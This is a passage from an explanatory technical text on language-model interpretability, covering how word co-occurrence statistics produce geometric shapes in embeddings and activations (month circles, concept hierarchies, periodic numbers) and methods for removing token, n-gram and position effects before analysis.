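$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The entry is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for two words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts.

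Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one fixed vector per word. Earlier work showed that these vectors approximately solve the problem of finding vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. Multiplying an eigenvector of the table by the table stretches it without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. In the solution, a word's coordinate on each axis is its entry in one eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. A model with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

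Researchers usually plot activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For these word vectors, PCA on a group of words gives the eigenvectors of that group's part of the table, after subtracting the group's average, so we can predict the plot from the table.

### Why the months form a circle

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that March and May have the same entry as December and February. Each row of the 12 by 12 table is then the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix like this is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves.

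To see why, number the months $j = 0, \dots, 11$ and write $c(d)$ for the entry of two months that are $d$ steps apart. Multiplying the table by a wave that goes round $k$ times a year gives

$$\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+d)}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}.$$

The sine terms drop out because $c(d)$ is the same in both directions. The wave comes back unchanged except for the factor $\lambda_k$, so it is an eigenvector. The same holds for the sine wave of that frequency, with the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. On the pair with $k=1$, month $j$ has the coordinates

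$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda_1}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right),$$

which is a point on a circle, 30 degrees from each of its neighbours.

As an invented example, suppose the entries fall by 28% with each month of distance, from 1 to 0.72, 0.51, 0.37, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.14. The constant wave has the largest eigenvalue, about 5.2, but it shifts all the months equally, so centring removes it. The once-a-year pair, with $\lambda_1 \approx 2.03$, accounts for 60% of the remaining variance, and the twice-a-year pair, with $\lambda_2 \approx 0.53$, accounts for 16%. A two-dimensional plot therefore shows a circle, and a three-dimensional plot adds the bends that researchers call ripples.

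Years don't wrap around, so their co-occurrence table isn't circulant. If its entries fall exponentially with the time between years, the components are still waves, though not with whole numbers of cycles, and the plot is an open curve. Places on a map aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues had to find the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map.

This also explains why linear probes can read coordinates. A straight line is a sum of waves, so a probe can rebuild a coordinate as a weighted sum of the components. When many items are evenly spaced on a loop, the first ten components account for 89% of the variance in position along it.

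### The tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, counted over 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They also took activations from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, after prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The co-occurrence table for months and years fitted the exponential form well. They predicted the shapes using the decay rate estimated from the table, and both the word vectors and Gemma's activations matched closely. The theory correctly predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes, because it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, while the real one has about as many negative as positive ones.

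The deviations also come from the text. In the word vectors, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia covers the wars so heavily that their years have unusual co-occurrence patterns. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For US states, the researchers left out Gemma's strongest component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Input statistics can also hide a shape. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues looked among the latents of sparse autoencoders for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". They found much better ones after removing directions that represent features such as word length.

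### The circle without the months

The circle can form without information from sentences that mention several months. Karkada and colleagues set all the month–month entries in the Wikipedia table to zero, the value for unrelated words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order when the vectors had 1,000 dimensions. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors' dot products would reproduce those zeros and the circle would disappear.

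Their explanation is that hundreds of other words also follow the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In their model, the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block always has 144 entries, so deleting it matters less as the vocabulary grows. A table with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words still recovered the circle, but a table with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words did not.

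The circle therefore comes from how the months co-occur with words across the whole vocabulary. A model would probably still learn it if its training data had no sentences that mention two months.

### Why principal component analysis draws waves and arches

The derivation for months needs only that the items have an order and that their similarity falls smoothly with distance in that order. PCA produces waves for any such items, so a smooth curve in a PCA plot is weaker evidence than it looks.

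Take five points in a row, where neighbours have a similarity of 0.7, points two steps apart 0.49, and so on. After centring, the first two components are

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −0.58 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Second component | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.43 | −0.13 | 0.34 |

The first component rises along the row. The second has to be uncorrelated with the first, and the smoothest way to do that is to fall and then rise. Plotting one against the other gives an arch, and no property of the items causes the bend. If five years of history or five steps in a recipe formed such an arch, it would show little more than that neighbours are similar.

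An untrained network can produce an arch as well. The cosine similarity of $\sqrt{s/t}$ that random causal attention produces between positions $s < t$ can be written as

$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{t}} = e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\ln t - \ln s)},$$

which is an exponential fall with distance, just as for the years, except that distance is measured on a logarithmic scale of position. A PCA plot of one text's attention outputs, rescaled to equal length, should therefore show a smooth curved path from the first token to the last, even though no weight has been trained.

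Whether the curve closes is more informative. The months form a circle only because December is about as similar to January as January is to February. If a model treated the year as a line, PCA would give an arch with January and December at its ends. Karkada and colleagues' theory attributes that difference to the text, in which the same seasons recur every year.

### Hierarchies and simplices

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a different geometry for concepts such as "animal" and "bird". They studied the unembedding, the table whose rows the model multiplies with its final activation to score each possible next token. They whitened the rows, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Then, for each concept, they looked for a vector whose dot product is the same for all of the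 concept's words and zero for other words.

Their main theorem concerns nested concepts. Steering a model towards "animal" should not change whether it prefers mammals to birds, so the "animal" vector should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird". For the same reason, it should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". They also argue that the vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a simplex, the general form of the triangle and the tetrahedron. They tested this on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They used 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy.

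A critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on cases that should not have this geometry. The same perpendicular vectors and simplices appeared for nonsense categories made of unrelated words, and for animal categories when a random matrix replaced the unembedding. The critique therefore calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

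A small example shows the reason. Suppose there are six tokens and enough dimensions for whitening to make their vectors $a, \dots, f$ perpendicular with length 1. Invent a category "blegg" that contains the first three tokens, with a subcategory "lant" that contains only the first. By the definition of Park and colleagues, the vectors are $\ell_{\text{blegg}} = (a+b+c)/3$ and $\ell_{\text{lant}} = a$, and

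$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

The theorem holds exactly even for meaningless categories. (The critique leaves out the division by 3, and without it the result is −2 instead of 0.) Gemma has too many tokens for all their vectors to be perpendicular, but unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions nearly are, so the relations still hold approximately. The simplex is even easier to get, since any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in one plane form a tetrahedron. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still reports triangles and tetrahedra among the vectors of related languages. Its finding that similar languages lie closer together is more informative, since random vectors would all be about equally far apart.

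The critique is convincing about the perpendicular vectors and the simplices, but less so about the rest. The "sadness" vector is supposed to separate sad words from everything else, so the theory predicts that words for joy will have a projection near zero on it. The critique counts this near-zero score as a problem because opposites should presumably score negative. Park and colleagues also held out some words of each concept when they estimated its vector. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which word. Shuffling keeps the lengths and angles of the vectors as a set, so high dimensions can't explain the pattern, and training did put the animals in a common direction.

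### Where the hierarchy comes from

Nava and Wyart (2026) explain the learned part in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They found that words co-occur more often the closer they are in the WordNet tree, and that the co-occurrence entries fall roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$ between two words. For a family of words about organisms, the fitted entries were $1.967\,e^{-1.235 d}$, or about 0.57 for a parent and child ($d = 1$) and 0.17 for two siblings ($d = 2$).

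The words "organism", "plant", "animal", "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" form a binary tree with "organism" at the root. Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves all distances in the tree unchanged, so the co-occurrence table has a mirror symmetry and therefore an eigenvector that is positive on the plant words and negative on the animal words. Its entry for "organism" is zero because that word is equally far from both branches and their contributions cancel. Similar eigenvectors separate "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish". With the fitted entries, the eigenvalue is 2.7 for plants against animals and 1.8 for each finer contrast. The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because it adds up the contributions of more words. Nava and Wyart proved that broader splits have larger eigenvalues for any full binary tree whose co-occurrence entries are positive and fall with distance.

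To test the prediction, they sampled thousands of binary trees from WordNet, each with three levels below the root, and measured how well the theory's leading eigenvectors matched those of the real vectors. Across many root words, both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembedding matched the theory far better than they did with shuffled word labels. This also answers part of the critique, because nonsense categories or random vectors would not be expected to split from coarse to fine.

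Nava and Wyart then showed that vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence formula reproduce the pattern Park and colleagues found, in which the difference between a child concept and its parent is nearly perpendicular to the parent. The pattern broke with a randomly chosen parent, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a child's words are also its parent's words and a random parent loses that overlap. In the "blegg" example, the cosine is 0 for the true parent and −0.5 for a wrong parent made of the other three tokens, even though the vectors carry no meaning. Nava and Wyart drew separate samples of 70% of the words for each concept, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

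Another proposed source of simplices is the training objective, rather than word co-occurrence. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites neural collapse, in which examples of each category gather at one corner of a simplex in the last layer of a trained classifier, and later work that applies the idea to next-token prediction.

### Periodic numbers

Number tokens are the clearest example of how a regularity in the data can look like a learned skill. Many tokenisers give each integer from 0 to 999 its own token. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves, produces spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 when applied to the embeddings in numerical order. Several researchers concluded that models learn the arithmetic of last digits.

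Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same spikes in every model they examined, including classical word embeddings. They also found the spikes in the raw counts of numbers in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers. A spike at period 10 therefore does not necessarily mean that one can read the last digit from an embedding.

They proved this with a simple construction. Write a number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit, and give it the one-dimensional embedding $e(n) = r + Bm$. The power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same for any $B$, because it depends only on the differences between the average embeddings for each last digit. If $B = 0.01$, the numbers 47, 57 and 48 have embeddings 7.04, 7.05 and 8.04, and simple cut-offs separate the sevens from the eights. If $B = 100$, the embeddings are 407, 507 and 408, and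 numbers with different last digits are so interleaved that a linear probe does hardly better than guessing.

Real networks can also have a spike at period 10 without learning separable digits. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and probed the number embeddings for the last digit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, probes scored 85 on a transformer and near 0 on an LSTM trained on the same text, even though the LSTM had a larger spike at period 10. Adding residual connections to the LSTM helped it learn separable digits.

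They also altered the transformer's training text to find out what the separable digits depend on:

| Training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the original frequencies | Chance |

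The spikes were nearly identical in all seven versions. They require only the frequencies of the numbers, whereas separable digits require information about how numbers co-occur with both the surrounding words and other numbers.

Word2vec vectors scored 29.3 on this test, well below the transformer's 45.0 with only one number per sequence. The shallow model therefore learns some of the structure of numbers, but less than the transformer does. Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance in all of these models, so the structure follows the decimal system.

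### What the layers add

The circle of months is learned, like the map of places in Pythia-160m's embeddings. But word vectors with no layers also have this circle, so finding it in a language model does not show that any layer computed it. The useful baseline for such a shape is a word-embedding model trained on similar text.

One detail of the month experiment does suggest that the layers contribute. The single vector for "May" from Wikipedia's co-occurrence statistics is out of place because it also reflects the verb, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they computed the axes. In Gemma, "May" takes its proper place when the prompt makes clear that it is a month, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. The prompts differ only in their last word, so random attention would add nearly the same vector to all twelve months and is unlikely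 to move "May" relative to the others.

Karkada and colleagues also point out that representations matter because the model uses their geometry. If the months lie on a circle, for example, a model can do calendar arithmetic by rotation. With January at 30 degrees and each month adding 30, November is at 330 degrees. Moving five months ahead adds 150 degrees, which gives 480, or 120 after subtracting a full turn, and April is at 120. Word2vec learns the circle but has no step that performs the rotation, which requires products of sines and cosines. If a transformer answers "five months after November" by rotating, its layers have learned the rotation, but the circle itself may come from word co-occurrence.

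There is some evidence that word co-occurrence produces shapes in the activations for numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models a number's activation as a helix, with one straight direction for its size and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) gave GPT-2 XL extra training on multiplication and found that the last 15 layers' contributions to the scores of possible answers were concentrated at periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, which are 10 divided by the whole numbers from 1 to 5. Fu and colleagues found that their model trained on normal text learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers markedly faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers, but the second model also lacked everything else that text teaches about numbers.

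The answer scores have the same weakness as the embeddings, since a model that merely gave round numbers higher scores would also produce a periodic pattern. Stronger evidence would come from changing a number's angle in the activations and checking whether the model's answer changes by the corresponding amount.

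## How are token identity, n-grams and position removed before analysis, and what can go wrong?

A circle of months or a readable position can appear in a deep layer's activations even if the layers did nothing to produce it. Comparing the trained network with a randomised one, or with a table of word vectors, shows how much of a finding could have arisen without learned computation in the layers. Researchers can also residualise the activations, which means subtracting what specified input statistics predict and analysing the remainder. A weak predictor leaves token identity in the remainder, while a strong one removes things that the network learned.

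### Subtracting the average for each token

The simplest method needs only averages. The researcher runs many texts through the network, groups the activations at one layer by token, and averages each group. An activation $h_i$ at a position that holds token $v_i$ then has the remainder

$$r_i = h_i - m_{v_i}, \qquad m_v = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{j:\,v_j = v} h_j,$$

where $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs. For one occurrence of "May", the remainder is the difference between this "May" and the average "May".

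Subtracting only the token's embedding from the residual stream can leave token identity behind, because what the layers add also depends on the token. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) split the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium into the embedding and the layers' combined additions. The embeddings had a length of about 3.1, while the additions grew from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The cosine similarity between the two parts was about −0.35. If that figure holds at layer 23, the additions have a component of about −3.4 along the embedding, which roughly cancels it. Subtracting the embedding would then leave a negative copy of it, and a probe can identify a token from a negative copy as easily as from the original. Subtracting the token's average activation avoids this problem because the average includes what the layers typically add for that token.

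### Separating token from position

A token's average also depends on where the token tends to occur. Suppose that one entry of the activation vector takes these values:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| "dog" | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The overall mean is 4. Both tokens average 4, so their effects are 0, and the effects of positions 1 and 2 are −2 and +2. Adding the mean and the effects predicts 2 for both tokens at position 1 and 6 for both at position 2. The remainders at positions 1 and 2 are +1 and −1 for "cat", and −1 and +1 for "dog". These remainders are the interaction, the part that depends on the combination of token and position.

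Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split activations in a similar way, but with whole texts in place of tokens. For the activation at position $t$ of text $c$, they write

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The position effect $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$, and the context effect $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions of text $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is what is left after subtracting these three terms. Statisticians call this decomposition a two-way analysis of variance.

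Using 6,400 texts, Song and Zhong found that position effects in GPT-2 were 0.84 times the size of the centred activations on web text, compared with 0.14 times in Llama 2, which has no position embeddings. The position effects lay in about 8 to 13 dimensions and often formed a spiral, while the context effects clustered by document or topic. The two kinds of effect were nearly perpendicular, so subtracting one hardly changes the other.

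They attribute the smoothness of the position effects to natural language, partly because a small transformer trained on addition had jagged ones. But they studied mostly trained networks, and random causal attention also produces smooth position effects. The addition result fits at least as well with the explanation that training destroyed smoothness that was there from the start.

This decomposition does not remove all input statistics. Song and Zhong note that the remainder still contains token-specific information, since token identity is not one of the factors. The context effect also causes a problem in language models that attend only to earlier tokens. It is an average over the whole text, so subtracting it makes the remainder at position 5 depend on the token at position 100, even though that token cannot affect the model's activation at position 5. A researcher who wants to remove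 only position can leave the context effect in.

Some researchers just drop the first token, whose activation is often extreme. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the share of variance along the top principal component with and without the first position. Dropping it cut that share from 96.66% to 3.89% in GPT-2, but only from 92.41% to 88.16% in Pythia-160M. In Pythia, the dominant direction also appears at later positions, so dropping one token doesn't remove it.

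### Regression on several variables at once

Real text is unbalanced, because some tokens occur mostly early and others mostly late. Suppose "cat" occurs nine times at position 1 and once at position 2, while "dog" occurs once at position 1 and nine times at position 2. With the values in the table above, the average is now 3.2 for "cat" and 6.4 for "dog", although neither token has any effect of its own. Subtracting token averages and then position averages would remove part of the position effect twice.

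A regression on both variables solves this. Let $x_i$ be a list of numbers describing the input at position $i$, with a 1 in the column for its token, a 1 in the column for its position and 0 in the other columns, plus a constant. The researcher fits a matrix $B$ on one set of texts and computes remainders on another:

$$\hat B = \arg\min_B \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{fit}} \|h_i - B x_i\|^2 + \lambda\|B\|^2, \qquad r_i = h_i - \hat B x_i \ \text{ for } i \in \text{test}.$$

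The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights for rare tokens from fitting noise. In the unbalanced example, with $\lambda = 0$, the regression gives position effects of −2 and +2 and token effects of 0, the same as in the balanced table.

The columns can also hold other variables, such as recurring pairs of tokens, sentence length or the token's embedding. Using the embedding removes only what depends linearly on it. Giving every token its own column removes more, because it takes out everything that depends on the token alone, including anything the MLPs compute from the token alone.

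Neuroscientists use this method to look for meaning beyond single words. Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals aspects of meaning composition*, took a language model's contextual embeddings, removed what the embeddings of the individual words could predict, and used the remainder, which they call "supra-word meaning", to predict brain recordings. In functional MRI, areas associated with word meaning also maintained supra-word meaning. They could not detect it with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of neural activity. A randomised network would also leave a remainder, because its nonlinear layers mix words in ways that a linear regression can't predict, so the method alone doesn't show that supra-word meaning comes from the model's training.

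Regression can't separate the effects of variables that always change together. *Semantic composition in experimental and naturalistic paradigms* compared single nouns with nouns in adjective–noun phrases. In the two-word material, single nouns were the first token and nouns in phrases were the second, so the researchers removed the effect of word position from each layer's activations. A position effect estimated from that material alone would include the effect of having an adjective, so subtracting it would remove both. The estimate has to come from text where nouns with and without adjectives occur at the same positions.

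### N-gram tables with back-off

Token averages don't account for recurring phrases. A researcher can average activations over bigrams or trigrams instead, but there are too many to estimate each average reliably. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion trigrams, and most of the distinct trigrams in a sample appear only once or twice.

N-gram language models have the same problem, and they solve it with back-off. *NGPU-LM* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, gives the rule. If the table has no entry for a token after a given context, the model drops the earliest word of the context and tries again, adding a correction $B$ for each step:

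$$W(\text{token} \mid \text{context}) = B(\text{context}) + W(\text{token} \mid \text{context}_{1:}).$$

The correction keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Average activations don't have to sum to 1, so a table of them can omit the correction and use the average for the longest n-gram that occurs often enough.

Suppose the researcher uses an n-gram's average activation only if the n-gram occurs at least 50 times. If "in early May" occurs 400 times, the researcher subtracts the average for that phrase. If "one drizzly May" occurs twice and "drizzly May" three times, the researcher subtracts the average for "May" instead.

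The network itself can also supply the prediction. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, fed models only the last few tokens of a text after a start marker and compared the result with the activation for the full text. In GPT-2 small, three tokens were generally enough for a close match at every layer. High cosine similarities are weak evidence, because activations often share a large common direction, so a test that compares tokens is more convincing. For 38,000 prompts, they checked which token in the vocabulary, run alone after the start marker, gave the most similar activation. In every model and layer they tested, the best match was the prompt's own last token, or a near-identical one such as the same word with a capital letter, more than 20% of the time. This held even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

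Running the network on only the last few tokens works even for an n-gram that occurs only once. But the longer the n-gram, the more learned computation the subtraction removes. For example, a probe might detect whether "May" names the month. In "in May", the preceding word shows that it does, so the bigram average includes whatever the layers worked out from that word, and subtracting the average removes what the probe would detect. If the n-gram is the full text, nothing is left, because the network always produces the same activation for the same text. A structure that remains after the subtraction therefore depends on more than the last $n$ tokens, but one that disappears didn't necessarily come from input statistics.

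### A lookup table inside the autoencoder

Dooms and Wilhelm built token removal into sparse autoencoders. They first studied a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35–45% of its latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. They attribute this to the training data, where some n-grams occur over a million times more often than others, so an autoencoder reduces its error most by memorising the common ones.

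Their tokenized autoencoder has an extra table $W_{\text{lookup}}$ with one vector per vocabulary item. The encoder stays the same. The reconstruction of activation $a_t$ for token $t$ becomes

$$\hat a_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(a_t) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t),$$

where $f(a_t)$ is the list of latent strengths, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the latents' directions and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the usual constant. The table's vectors start from the activations that each token produces alone after the start marker, scaled by a factor of about 0.5. They then train along with the rest, at a higher learning rate because each one receives far fewer updates than a latent does. With the table handling what is typical of each token, the latents have less reason to.

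At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized autoencoders matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer latents firing. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary autoencoders' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. On Pythia-1.4B, replacing layer 12 activations with an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for a tokenized one. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. The Pythia autoencoders were undertrained, with only 70 million training tokens.

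Dooms and Wilhelm also scored latents by hand without knowing which autoencoder they came from. Complexity runs from 1 for latents that fire on a single token to 5 for deep meaning, and consistency from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for no exceptions:

| Autoencoder | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Public autoencoder for GPT-2 small | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard, with lookup table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
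| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK, with lookup table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The lookup table raised the latents' complexity in both designs without clearly changing their consistency. The researchers scored only 20 latents and call the results preliminary. In an automated check, fewer latents in the tokenized TopK autoencoder responded fully to the last token alone, which also suggests greater complexity.

The online write-up, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, reports that between 10% and 50% of the latents in the GPT-2 autoencoders never fired properly, up to twice as many as in ordinary ones. A reader objected that the lookup table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of about 12,000, so better reconstruction might come from size alone. Dooms and Wilhelm had not run the fair comparison, which would use an ordinary autoencoder with as many latents as the tokenized one has latents and table entries together.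 They had found that a tokenized autoencoder with 8 latents per dimension beat an ordinary one with 64, but they had trained these autoencoders on only 130 million tokens.

The table doesn't strictly residualise the activations, because the encoder still receives the token's part of each one. The same reader suggested removing that part from the encoder's input by subtracting the table's vector before encoding and adding it back afterwards. Without that change, some latents may still fire on single tokens.

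This method could help test whether token latents explain the high scores that Heap and colleagues got from randomised transformers. If they do, a tokenized autoencoder should have few explainable latents left on a randomised network but many on a trained one.

Instead of removing token latents, researchers can check for them afterwards. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured the share of a latent's total activation that came from its 30 strongest tokens, a simpler measure related to token distribution entropy. This share was above one half for 30% to 78% of the latents that looked most like "reasoning" latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

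### Linear concept erasure

Subtracting averages requires knowing the token or label at each position. Concept erasure needs labels only to find the directions in activation space that carry a concept, which it then removes from every activation.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the standard method, which changes activations so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average output on a class depends only on the class mean, so for the usual loss functions, its loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, that replacement makes every input the same, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess. Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the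 labels.

Many edits would equalise the means. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, and $W$ whitens the data (equalises its variance in all directions). $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of each activation that is linearly related to the concept. After gender was erased from BERT's activations for short biographies, linear classifiers could no longer recover it, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

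Erasure by direction suits concepts with few classes. With $k$ classes it removes up to $k-1$ directions, so erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT removed 17 of its 768 dimensions. Token identity has tens of thousands of classes, whose means differ in every direction, so erasing it this way would remove all 768 dimensions and turn every activation into $\mu$. For tokens, the workable version uses the label at each position. The paper calls it Oracle LEACE and shows that it equals the residual of an ordinary regression on the labels. When each token has its own label, this method subtracts the token's average activation and adds back the overall mean.

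The paper also applied LEACE to part of speech in whole language models. It erased the tags at the input to every layer in turn, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasures had already changed. It used about 4.2 million tokens for fitting and a separate sample of the same size for testing. The numbers are prediction losses in bits per byte of text, so lower is better:

| | LLaMA 7B | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
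|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| SAL, an older erasure method | 3.24 | 3.53 | 4.17 |
| Token frequencies only, no network | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The paper concludes that the models rely heavily on part of speech, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. After erasure, Pythia-6.9B predicts the next token less well than token frequencies alone would, so the erasure must have damaged more than grammar. Part of speech is correlated with token identity ("the" is always a determiner), so erasing it also removes some information about the tokens. SAL, which doesn't adjust for correlations between dimensions, did even more damage, and the paper notes that using SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

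### Conditional probing

Conditional probing leaves the activations unchanged and gives the probe the input statistics as well. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) identifies a flaw in the usual comparison, which subtracts the score of a probe on a baseline $B$, such as the word's embedding, from the score of a probe on the activations $\phi$. Suppose word identity determines the part of speech of 90 words in 100, and a layer encodes the part of speech of only the other 10. The layer scores much lower than the baseline, so the comparison gives a negative result, although the layer holds exactly the information that requires context.

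Their method trains one probe on the embedding and the activations together, and one on the embedding with zeros in place of the activations. The result is the difference in performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

In the example, the score is 100 − 90 = 10 points. A layer loses nothing by discarding what the embedding already provides.

Hewitt and colleagues compared both methods on the LSTM language model ELMo, using linear probes. Scores are in bits, and a higher score means that the activations helped the probe more:

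| Property | Usual comparison, layer 1 | Usual comparison, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang suspected that the second layer seems to encode grammar less well partly because word identity is harder to read there. Conditional probing supports this for parts of speech, where it halves the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a transformer, the usual comparison shows part-of-speech information fading in later layers, but the information that the embedding doesn't supply persists much deeper. For sentiment and named entities, conditioning on the embedding did not change the trend across layers.

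Conditional probing and residualising are closely related. For an ordinary linear regression probe, using the activations as inputs alongside the embedding raises the explained variance by exactly as much as the residualised activations explain on their own, at least on the data used for fitting. The methods can differ for classifiers and nonlinear probes, which may combine the embedding with the activations.

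A single word's embedding is a weak baseline $B$ for claims about training, because an untrained network also mixes in neighbouring words and would get a positive conditional score. Adding the neighbours' embeddings and the position makes $B$ stronger. A stricter baseline is the activations of a randomised network on the same text, since the score then measures what the trained network's activations add to them.

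### Averages that contain the data point

If an n-gram occurs once, its average is the activation itself, so subtracting the average leaves a remainder of exactly zero. With $k$ occurrences, the subtraction removes $1/k$ of the variance around the true mean, or half of it for two occurrences. Rare n-grams therefore have short remainders whatever the network does with them. A cluster analysis might group them together, or a nonlinear probe might learn to detect them from the length of the remainder alone.

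Computing the averages on separate texts removes this artefact but leaves noise. An average over $m$ occurrences adds $1/m$ of the variance to the remainder, so a single occurrence doubles it. Backing off to shorter n-grams helps with both problems. A smoother version blends the two averages according to how much data there is:

$$\tilde m_g = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,\bar h_g + \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\,\tilde m_{g'},$$

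where $\bar h_g$ is the average for n-gram $g$, $g'$ is the same n-gram without its first token, and $\kappa$ is a constant. With $\kappa = 50$, a trigram that occurs 5 times gets 9% of the weight and its last two tokens get 91%. A trigram that occurs 950 times gets 95%.

Fitting and test data should be split by document. If they are split by token, tokens from the same passage can end up in both sets, and the average activation for a rare word then includes the passage's topic. Copied text causes the same problem across documents. The words of a software licence occur in nearly identical contexts every time, so subtracting an average computed from one copy removes almost the whole activation in another. Deleting duplicate passages before the split prevents this.

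### Traces that stay, and traces that the subtraction adds

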